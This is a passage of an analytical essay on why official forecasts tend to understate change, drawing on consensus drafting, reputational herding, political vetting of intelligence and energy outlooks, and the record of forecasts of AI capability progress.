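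The agreed sentence doesn't help readers decide whether to take the precaution. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means 0 to 33%, which could justify either decision. Guidelines for American analysts define it as roughly 20 to 45%, which would justify the precaution. But three of the five agencies believe the probability is lower than that, so they can accept the word only by using it more loosely than the guidelines allow.

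"Unlikely" also hides how much the decision depends on one agency's forecast. Without that forecast of 60%, the mean falls to 15% and the precaution is no longer worth taking. Readers who see only the agreed sentence have no reason to ask whether that agency knew something the others did not, as they would if they saw all five numbers.

Averaging numbers is also a compromise, but it usually improves accuracy. The five agencies' Brier scores average 0.617 if the government collapses and 0.097 if it survives. Their mean forecast of 24% scores 0.578 and 0.058, which is better by 0.039 in both cases. Whenever forecasts differ, their mean scores better than the forecasts do on average, because its squared error equals their average squared error minus their variance. So the more the agencies disagree, the more the government gains by averaging their forecasts instead of picking an agency at random.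 Combining forecasts also improved accuracy in a 2022 tournament.

The mean isn't always the best choice. In the example, the median would have the better expected score if the true probability were below 19.5%, and no average can correct an error that all five agencies share. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) warns that when experts forecast quantities, their errors include such extreme outliers that the average may never stabilize, however many experts contribute. One agency that overestimates the number of refugees a thousandfold can ruin the average. Averages of probabilities are less vulnerable because no probability can exceed 100%.

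Bargaining over words loses information even when everyone is honest. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) found that replacing the numbers in 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament with coarse categories, like those intelligence analysts use, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Readers may also misunderstand the words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, but the officer who chose the phrase later said he had thought failure much more likely.

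Stastny and Lehner compared probabilities from a prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet on events, with probabilities that analysts inferred from written intelligence reports. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome. The reply *Too soon to tell* found that the same analysts' own forecasts, each made alone, were as accurate as the market's. Combining many views may therefore not explain the market's advantage over the reports. The reports may have lost information that individuals had, or the analysts may have misread them.

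### Shading views before the meeting

Analysts may adjust their views before anyone starts to draft. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to show that managers who care about their reputation can rationally copy one another and ignore what they privately know. The model is about investment, but the same reasoning could apply to forecasters. The following example uses the simplified version in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011).

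Anna and Ben each have to say whether a government will survive, which starts at even odds. Each of them has a 50% chance of being an able analyst, and neither knows whether they are. An able analyst gets a hint that is right 80% of the time, and if both are able they get the same hint. An analyst who isn't able gets a random one. Anna speaks first and says that the government will survive, but Ben's hint points to a collapse. Once the outcome is known, their employer works out how likely it is that Ben is able, assuming that he reported his hint honestly:

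| | Ben turns out right | Ben turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Anna | 65% | 46% |
| Ben contradicts Anna | 53% | 13% |

Anna's hint and Ben's cancel each other out, so Ben still considers both outcomes equally likely. His expected reputation is 56% if he agrees with Anna and 33% if he contradicts her, so he keeps his warning to himself. Being wrong along with Anna would do him little harm, because able analysts who see the same evidence make the same mistakes. He would also gain little if he alone were right, because two able analysts would have agreed, so their disagreement shows that at least one of them isn't able.

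An employer who understands Ben's incentives will learn nothing from his agreement. Similarly, when five agencies all call a collapse unlikely, they may be giving fewer than five independent opinions.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally does not. Suppose the hints are independent but the chance of survival starts at 60%. Anna's hint and Ben's opposite one again cancel out, leaving survival at 60%, so predicting survival is better for Ben's reputation. This version fits official foresight well, because most discontinuities start out less likely than continuity. If Ben can only answer yes or no, predicting survival is also his honest best guess, but it does harm because nobody learns that he had a reason to worry.

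Copying in this model does not always favour the status quo, because with even odds and shared mistakes, Ben would also copy Anna if she predicted a collapse. The model shows only that sensible people could behave this way. Measuring how often intelligence analysts do so would require records of what they believed before they heard their colleagues.

### The missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies completed an estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba, which concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. The agencies considered the possibility of medium-range nuclear missiles, but judged that deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. An introduction in the CIA's collection of Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board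 of National Estimates*, ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence estimates.

Kent argued in his defence that the evidence had not supported any other conclusion. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, out of more than a thousand, that might have pointed to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most three of them should have caused alarm, and all three had arrived too late for the estimate. Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and missiles in Cuba seemed likely to provoke an American attack. Kent wrote that his office missed the decision because it could not believe that Nikita Khrushchev would make such a mistake. He felt partly vindicated because Khrushchev did misjudge the American reaction.

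A low probability may have been justified in September, and Kent was right that if estimators warn of every worst case, their readers will stop listening. But precedent is a poor guide to whether a leader is about to break with it, and the estimators did not give a number. Kent recalled their judgement as "highly unlikely", which could mean 2% or 15%. A president deciding how often to send spy planes over Cuba might have acted differently on each.

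The estimate also omitted the doubts that the CIA's own director, John McCone, cabled to Washington while abroad on his honeymoon. He suspected that the Soviet Union was sending missiles, because he thought the advanced air defences it was installing must be there to protect something. His case shows that a consensus text can leave out an important minority view, but it doesn't prove that bargaining caused the error. The estimators seem to have largely agreed with each other, so averaging their probabilities would probably have given the wrong answer too.

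Kent's explanation of why his office did not revise the estimate in early October points to a clearer problem with the procedure. The office reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and firm new evidence supported a significantly different judgement. Kent thought the new reports would at most have justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about the uncertainty. In the example with five agencies, a shift from 10 to 25% might fail the same test, even though it would make the precaution worth taking. Constant revision would also take a lot of work, since Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year. But with a rule like this, the old judgement stands until the evidence for a change is strong, and by then there may be little time to act.

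Kent had written very well about the risk of clinging to a comfortable hypothesis, and was sure his colleagues had avoided it. Michael Douglas Smith (2007) reviewed this defence in *The Perils of Analysis* and concluded that being aware of mental traps is not enough.

### The hazards of single-outcome forecasting

In 1984 Willis Armstrong and other members of a panel that advised the CIA's director published *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting*, a study of the estimates that preceded several major surprises, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. They found that the analysts' basic difficulty was recognising qualitative change when trends and precedents were of little help. Analysts had usually presented one outcome as the most likely, and the panel believed this reinforced a bias towards the status quo.

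Drafting by consensus probably encourages forecasters to extrapolate the status quo. Agencies can agree on one plausible outcome more easily than on how much weight to give each alternative, and the outcome they all find plausible will often be the continuation of a current trend.

By 1984, the CIA was teaching its analysts about the problem. The syllabus for its training course *Intelligence Successes and Failures* lists a prejudice towards the continuity of trends among the barriers to good analysis. It also uses the Cuban missiles to illustrate a paradox in which the more outrageous a gamble is, the less anyone expects it, and so the less risky it becomes for the person who takes it. But the syllabus also lists analysts' resistance to serious coordination as a barrier, so the course designers did not think the answer was simply to let everyone write alone.

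Armstrong's panel chose its cases because the estimates had failed, so the study is good evidence that the habit contributed to some serious errors but much weaker evidence about the average estimate.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made the best-known argument that scientific assessments understate change. In *Climate change prediction*, they proposed that scientists "err on the side of least drama" by demanding stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for unremarkable ones. Unlike the herding model, their hypothesis predicts the direction of the error.

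Brysse and colleagues drew mainly on earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with outcomes. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than climate models had simulated.

Their most detailed case is the IPCC's 2007 report. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available models could reproduce. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, made rough estimates by simpler methods or presented its total as a probable minimum. Instead it calculated the effects it understood, such as the expansion of warmer water. It assumed that the flow of ice into the sea, the process it understood least, would stay about the same, which was in effect a no-change forecast. This gave a sea-level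 rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres.

Several of those authors told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. The simpler methods were new, and research on them had not yet passed peer review. But leaving out a possibly large acceleration is also a judgement, and it can only lower the total. The authors also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release.

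Scientists made these decisions, not government delegates, so the line-by-line approval cannot be the main explanation. Brysse and colleagues suspect that scientists become more cautious when they write an assessment as a group. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested to them that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than what they published. He thought they were protecting their credibility.

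Scientists had reason to worry about false alarms. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. A warmer end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. If scientists are generally attacked more for overstating a danger than for understating it, a scientist who cares about her reputation will choose the lower of two equally defensible estimates.

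Global temperature is an exception. One comparison cited by Brysse and colleagues found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, while the next three, taken together, were in line with observations. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. That rose to 14 after they accounted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg objects that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

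Brysse and colleagues do not dispute this. They describe the later reports' record as tending towards either no bias or underestimation, a much weaker claim than their title might suggest. Some of the comparisons they cite also use largely the same data, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Their evidence is most convincing for processes that models represented badly. The IPCC's scientists published reliable projections of temperature, for which they had well-tested models, but tended to leave out or hold constant what they could not model. If other assessment bodies do the same, they will understate change most in the processes they understand poorly.

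The IPCC has since found a way to include such possibilities. In 2021 governments approved a summary stating that sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. So a dramatic outcome can get through line-by-line approval, at least when it is labelled as uncertain and the chapters support it.

### Agreement as a source of authority

Consensus also gives a report authority, because a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. The word "discernible" was weaker than "appreciable", but the oil exporters had accepted it, and the finding influenced the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

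In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that governments trust assessments that take account of their priorities and circumstances. He adds that findings scientists produce in complete isolation may be irrelevant to policymakers. But he acknowledges that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility. The founders of the UN's new AI panel chose to involve governments less than the IPCC does.

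This is a strong argument for having an agreed text, but a weak one for publishing nothing else. Governments could endorse "unlikely" and still publish the five probabilities behind it. Publishing them might make agreement harder, since a delegation may accept a vague sentence because it can interpret it in its own way.

Agreement also takes time. The IPCC needs six to seven years for each round of reports, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC's authors had access to drafts of some of the new research on ice sheets, but it missed the deadline for the 2007 report, and the IPCC did not publish its next full assessment of sea-level rise until 2013.

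## Political vetting and pressure from funders

When agencies draft by consensus, any of several parties can weaken a sentence. A single party can do the same if it appoints the forecasters, pays for their work or reviews their drafts. In political vetting, officials with a stake in a forecast's conclusions review it before release. Their changes sometimes improve the draft, and outsiders who see only the published version usually can't tell improvement from interference.

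### Four routes of influence

Officials and funders can edit or block a text, choose its authors or threaten the budget. Sometimes they need do nothing, because the forecasters guess what they want and write accordingly. Each route would leave different evidence, and an investigator would have to rule out an innocent explanation for each:

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation |
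|---|---|---|
| Editing or blocking a text | Successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change | The reviewer found a real mistake |
| Choosing the authors | Dismissals that follow unwelcome findings, and different forecasts afterwards | The old authors did poor work |
| Threatening the budget | A threat, then a change that the agency's own rules do not explain | New data or laws justified the change |
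| Self-censorship | Private forecasts that differ from the published ones, which are closer to what superiors want | Discussion with colleagues changed the analysts' minds |

Editing is the easiest to prove because it leaves documents or witnesses. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, describes a case from Baghdad in 2005. A general who was due to brief the president within the hour sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did.

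Reviewers can also bias a forecast without changing any numbers themselves. Suppose the right forecast for growth is 2%, and honest analysts are equally likely to arrive at 1, 2 or 3%. The finance ministry accepts 2 or 3%, but if the draft says 1%, it asks the analysts to start again from scratch and accepts whatever they get the second time. The analysts then publish 1% only one time in nine, and their average forecast is 2.33%. Each request for a second look may have been reasonable. An evaluator could find the bias only by knowing that the ministry never questioned the high forecasts.

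Threats to a budget are often public, but their effect is hard to show. The World Bank provides an unusually well-documented case, though it involved a ranking and not a forecast. In 2017, while the bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase, its staff calculated that China would fall from 78th to 85th place in a ranking of business regulation. China stayed at 78th in the published ranking. Investigators hired by the bank concluded in 2021 that its leaders had pressed the staff to improve China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those leaders, disputed the findings. The investigators could read internal emails and question the staff, which outsiders can rarely do.

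Curlee thinks indirect pressure is probably the hardest kind to prove, because analysts who give in to it can tell themselves that someone persuaded them. Anonymous forecasts would help reveal it. If analysts bet on a coup in an internal prediction market while their signed reports called the government stable, that would be good evidence of self-censorship. But this test would fail if officials had replaced the analysts with people who sincerely held the convenient view.

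### The end of Global Trends

The Strategic Futures Group, a team in the National Intelligence Council, wrote Global Trends. A new edition usually came out in the first months of a presidential term, so staff did most of the work under one administration and the next one released it. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. When the 2025 edition was due, the director was Tulsi Gabbard, whom Donald Trump had appointed at the start of his second term.

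In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had earlier led the Strategic Futures Group. Curlee connects the dismissals to an assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The White House had asked whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States, and Curlee, who worked there at the time, passed on the request. The council found that the government had not. Gabbard's chief of staff pressed Collins to "rethink" the finding, but he refused. But ODNI later said it had removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information.

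Whatever the reason for the firings, other analysts could conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president's agenda. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said staff could conclude nothing else without evidence to justify the firings (PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*).

That August, Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group and withheld its draft. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, the group had neglected its purpose, and members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis to advance political aims that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

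This statement combines two complaints. A breach of analytic standards would be a good reason to send a draft back for correction, but ODNI gave no example of one. Conflict with the president's priorities is not a flaw in a forecast, because a prediction that droughts will get worse is right or wrong regardless of the president's energy policy. Arguing for particular policies would have been a real breach, but nobody outside the government can check whether the draft did so because ODNI has not released it.

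Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason. The reorganisation was meant to save more than $700 million a year, and ODNI listed estimated savings for four other bodies it was closing or shrinking, but none for the Strategic Futures Group. General impatience with long-range work may have contributed. In the same document, ODNI said Gabbard had told the agencies' research arm to concentrate on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts that might never become relevant.

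Former officials told The New York Times that the real problem was the content, because some of the warnings, especially about climate change, had become politically inconvenient for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* also reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Global Trends ever had a political agenda. Sullivan is not a neutral witness, since staff wrote much of the draft while he was in office.

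Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, found the accusation nonsensical. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, he argues that hardly any other intelligence product is so far removed from debates about current policy. Global Trends described distant problems that governments might face, without recommending solutions. Many outsiders also contributed, and the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* thanks think tanks, universities, business leaders and students, among others.

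With so many contributors, a secret plot is unlikely. Their number doesn't fully rule out political bias, because experts from many institutions can share the same outlook, and critics had accused earlier editions of repeating conventional wisdom. But a shared outlook would be a reason to consult different people for the next edition, not to stop publishing.

The agencies' annual threat assessment, which Congress requires, gives some indirect evidence about the motive. The March 2025 edition left out climate change, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Senator Angus King pointed out that the subject had been in all 11 previous reports and asked who had decided to remove it. Gabbard answered that she had focused on the most extreme and direct threats (Asia Times, 2025). The 2026 edition also left out climate change.

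In 2019, during Trump's first term, the agencies warned at length about climate hazards, so a Republican president's priorities alone do not explain the omission. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, notes that the latest edition's Arctic section describes the region as increasingly "accessible" without explaining why. A focus on urgent threats could explain the lack of a climate chapter, but it hardly explains leaving out the reason the Arctic is becoming more accessible. Sikorsky used to help run the Strategic Futures Group, so she has a stake in the dispute, but anyone can compare the published assessments.

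The agencies do not seem to have falsified the analysis that remained. David Ignatius of The Washington Post compared the 2024 and 2025 editions and found that the threats were now listed in an order that suited the president, but he found no sign that anyone had forced analysts to change specific evidence (quoted in Nicholson, 2025, *U.S. Intelligence and National Security 2025*). Some passages were identical. Checking each statement in the 2025 edition for accuracy would therefore have missed most of the political influence.

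ODNI itself says it blocked the draft, so only its motive is in dispute. The former officials' account seems more likely than ODNI's, given how the administration treated climate elsewhere. Releasing the draft with the reviewers' comments could largely settle the question.

The council lost more staff the next year. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, the acting director of national intelligence. According to *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. Trump had asked him to shrink the whole office, which Trump considered far too large (ABC News, *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*, 2026), so these dismissals are not evidence of a campaign against long-range forecasting in particular.

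Jay Clayton took over as director in August. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional functions. By November he was asking some former staff to come back (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). There is no sign so far that this includes Global Trends. A new team would need months to produce an edition, and on the old schedule the next one would be due in early 2029, eight years after the last.

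In the meantime, the main public forecast from American intelligence is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which covers threats "primarily during the next year". Over one year, a forecast that little will change is usually right. Closing Global Trends therefore shifted official forecasts towards continuity even if nobody altered a prediction, because the remaining report hardly covers the period in which large changes become likely.

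Other organisations could fill much of the gap, since secret information adds little to forecasts made decades ahead. Germany and Britain have published assessments of environmental risks to security. In the United States, former National Intelligence Council forecasters publish the Stimson Center's annual *Top Ten Global Risks*. But American officials can ignore an outside report more easily than one from their own agencies.

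### The American threat to the IEA

The US government has also objected to the IEA's scenarios. The agency left its Current Policies Scenario out of the 2020 to 2024 editions, and by 2024 all of its remaining scenarios showed fossil fuel demand peaking by 2030. The oil industry disputed this, and in 2024 Republicans on a House committee asked the agency to restore the old scenario.

In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the projected peak "total nonsense". *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, reports that he said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. The United States pays 14% of the agency's budget. If it left, the other members would have to pay about 16% more (14 ÷ 86) to cover its share, which they could probably afford. Losing the world's largest oil producer as a member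 might harm the agency more than losing the money.

The IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario that November, with oil demand still rising in 2050. It said American pressure was not the reason. It said the outlook had become more uncertain, and that it had discussed its approach with all its member governments, which were interested in seeing several scenarios. The United States is one of those governments, so this explanation doesn't rule out American influence. When Inside Climate News asked whether pressure had played a part, the agency did not reply before publication.

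Critics of the decision point to its timing and the reaction in Washington. Corporate Knights' *Is the International Energy Agency bending to Big Oil?* reports that just before the outlook appeared, two senior congressional Republicans wrote to congratulate the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, on a "course correction" their colleagues had been requesting. The letter shows that they liked the result, but politicians often claim credit for things they did not cause. Guy Prince of Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, said the agency had clearly been under a lot of pressure over its funding.

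Dave Jones of Ember, an energy think tank, objected most to the scenario's prominence. He had expected the IEA to publish it as a secondary case, not to give it the same weight as the Stated Policies Scenario. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that electric cars would stop gaining ground outside Europe and China, because sales had been rising every year in many important emerging markets (Inside Climate News' *International Energy Report Projects a Slower Transition to Renewables*).

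There was also a serious case for restoring it. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Neil Atkinson, a former head of the IEA's oil markets division, and Adam Sieminski, a former head of the US Energy Information Administration, argue that the IEA's earlier scenarios depended on promises that governments were not keeping. They say that governments were weakening their support for electric cars, that use of oil, gas and coal reached a record in 2025, and that the world was adding renewable energy without giving up other fuels. They worry that companies that believe in an early peak in demand will invest too little in new supply and cause a shortage.

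Their evidence supports including such a scenario, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were wrong. Record demand in 2025 is compatible with a peak in 2030. Atkinson and Sieminski consider fossil fuels' share of world energy use little changed, at 87% in 2010, 81.5% in 2023 and 80.6% in 2024. If these figures are comparable, the share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year until 2023 and by 0.9 points in 2024, though one year isn't enough to show that the decline is speeding up.

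They also point out that the IEA raised its stated-policies projection of oil demand between the 2024 and 2025 editions, by 1.3 million barrels a day for 2035, or a little over 1%, and by nearly 4 million for 2050. Some of the revisions followed from the agency's normal rules. The 2025 edition projects 30% less growth in American renewable energy by 2035 than the 2024 edition did, because the Trump administration had reversed American policy. The IEA also moved its projected peak in gas demand five years later, mainly because of American policy and lower gas prices. These revisions are poor evidence of political pressure, since an independent agency following the same rules would have made them too.

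No such rule required the IEA to restore the Current Policies Scenario or set how prominent it should be. If American pressure had an effect, it was probably on those two decisions. Internal plans from before July 2025 would be the best evidence, because they would show whether the agency already meant to bring the scenario back.

Campaigners had put pressure on the IEA over this scenario before the United States did. They complained that it understated the growth of renewable energy, and the agency dropped it in 2020. They were right about the growth, as the IEA's solar projections show. Still, who complained is not enough to make the scenario's removal a sensible response to criticism and its return a surrender. One difference between the two cases is that the United States, unlike the campaigners, could threaten to take away 14% of the agency's budget.

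The pressure also had limits. After the 2025 outlook, Neil Grant of Climate Analytics, a climate research institute, worried that the IEA would next remove its scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, but the agency kept it in 2026. Adding a scenario does less harm than distorting one, because readers can still use the others. But Birol said that the agency doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. Without them, readers may reasonably assume that two scenarios presented together are about equally likely.

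### Think tanks and their donors

Many think tanks that publish long-range forecasts depend on donors with strong views about the future. There is little evidence on whether those donors influence the forecasts. Apparently nobody has scored a large set of think-tank forecasts and compared the errors with the think tanks' funding sources.

Think tanks often deny such influence in advance. *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), a ten-year outlook from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, states that the council and its donors do not determine the report's conclusions. If that is true, donors did not edit or block the text, but they can still affect what a think tank writes by paying for work on some subjects and not others, or by not renewing a grant.

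The closest evidence comes from research on nuclear weapons policy. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed people in the field. They concluded that money from parties with an interest in nuclear weapons restricted intellectual freedom, partly through self-censorship. Interviews are good evidence that people feel pressure, but they cannot show how much that pressure changes forecasts, and the study covered policy analysis in general rather than forecasting specifically.

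Researchers have measured the effect of financial interests more directly in stock markets. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) found that, among companies that had recently gone public, shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had managed the sale did worse than shares recommended by other analysts. They could make this comparison because many analysts judge similar companies and the results arrive within months. It is harder to make for think tanks, which rarely give probabilities and whose long-range forecasts may take decades to check.

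Donors also tend to choose think tanks that already agree with them, so a match between a donor's interests and a forecast is weak evidence of pressure. Carbon Tracker and Ember thought the IEA's Current Policies Scenario was unrealistic, while the National Center for Energy Analytics, which published Atkinson and Sieminski's critique, welcomed the scenario. Each organisation would probably have thought the same with different donors. A better test would compare a think tank's forecasts before and after a major donor arrived or left.

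### The direction of the bias

Those who vet a forecast push it towards what they prefer. In the disputes over Global Trends and the IEA, the Trump administration wanted less emphasis on climate change and a longer future for fossil fuels, so its pressure favoured continuity. In other cases, governments have wanted forecasters to predict or report change.

Curlee gives examples from American intelligence. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to make it look as though the United States was winning the war. During the Nixon and Ford administrations, officials pressed for harsher judgements of Soviet military power. The White House also wanted the National Intelligence Council to find a Venezuelan invasion plan, and the council's leaders lost their jobs after finding none.

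The best systematic evidence comes from government budgets. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Jeffrey Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP after one year, 0.8% after two years and 1.5% after three. Growth forecasts were also too optimistic, and the bias was larger during booms.

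During a boom, optimism is a kind of status-quo bias. If officials assume that high growth will last, tax revenue seems permanent and saving seems unnecessary. But optimism can also lead officials to predict too much change. American and British forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too favourable by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the two countries' average deficits. Their governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

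Frankel's comparison of countries under different rules is stronger evidence of political influence than optimism alone, because a single deep recession makes almost any set of forecasts look too hopeful. Euro area governments must keep deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries. A government about to break the limit can meet it on paper by forecasting more growth, without cutting spending or raising taxes. Chile, where independent experts supply key assumptions, largely avoided the bias.

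International organisations may have similar incentives. *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland, 2008) examined the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that owed the fund a lot of money received lower inflation forecasts. Countries that voted in the UN General Assembly with the United States, the fund's most powerful member, also received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached.

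Dreher and his co-authors called the result for borrowers "defensive forecasting", because a prediction of high inflation would suggest that the fund's own loan was failing. A more innocent explanation is that when the fund lends to a government, it normally assumes the government will carry out the agreed reforms, so its forecasts are partly conditional on success. That could explain the optimism about borrowers, but not why forecasts depend on UN votes and the date of an election. If a borrower already has high inflation, an inflation forecast that is too low also predicts too much change.

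These studies cover forecasts of a few years at most, and the bias may not keep growing over the ten to thirty years that official foresight covers. Most ministers will have left office by then, so they have less reason to care about the numbers. But they know that nobody will be able to check the forecasts for decades, and a long-range forecast can still affect ministers today if it suggests that a current policy will fail.

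## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

Forecasters can make large errors even when no official or donor puts pressure on them. Some of the clearest examples concern AI, because since 2022 several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts of its progress and compared some of them with what happened. No ministry reviewed these forecasts, and the forecasters spoke only for themselves, so they did not have to agree on a text.

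### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had given these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

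| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The errors were large and all in the same direction. But faster progress in language models made all four outcomes more likely, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated surprises would be.

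The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

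Experts predicted more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were closer to the actual outcomes on AI but further from them on climate technology. Across all resolved questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. The AI experts may have done better on AI partly because of what they knew, but it could also be because specialists generally expect a lot from the technology they study.

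Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have been completely wrong about the Olympiad. An average over 38 questions can hide an error like that, so the algorithms' success is no reason to use them to forecast AI.

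The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

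### A panel that answers every month

The participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, an excuse that later forecasters lack. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the institute started in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, consisted of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answered the same questions.

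The experts still underestimated progress on at least one benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that the section had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a handful of problems could make a five-year forecast wrong.

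In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a better measure for long-range forecasting, called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on various software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both are measured in the time people need, however long the model takes.

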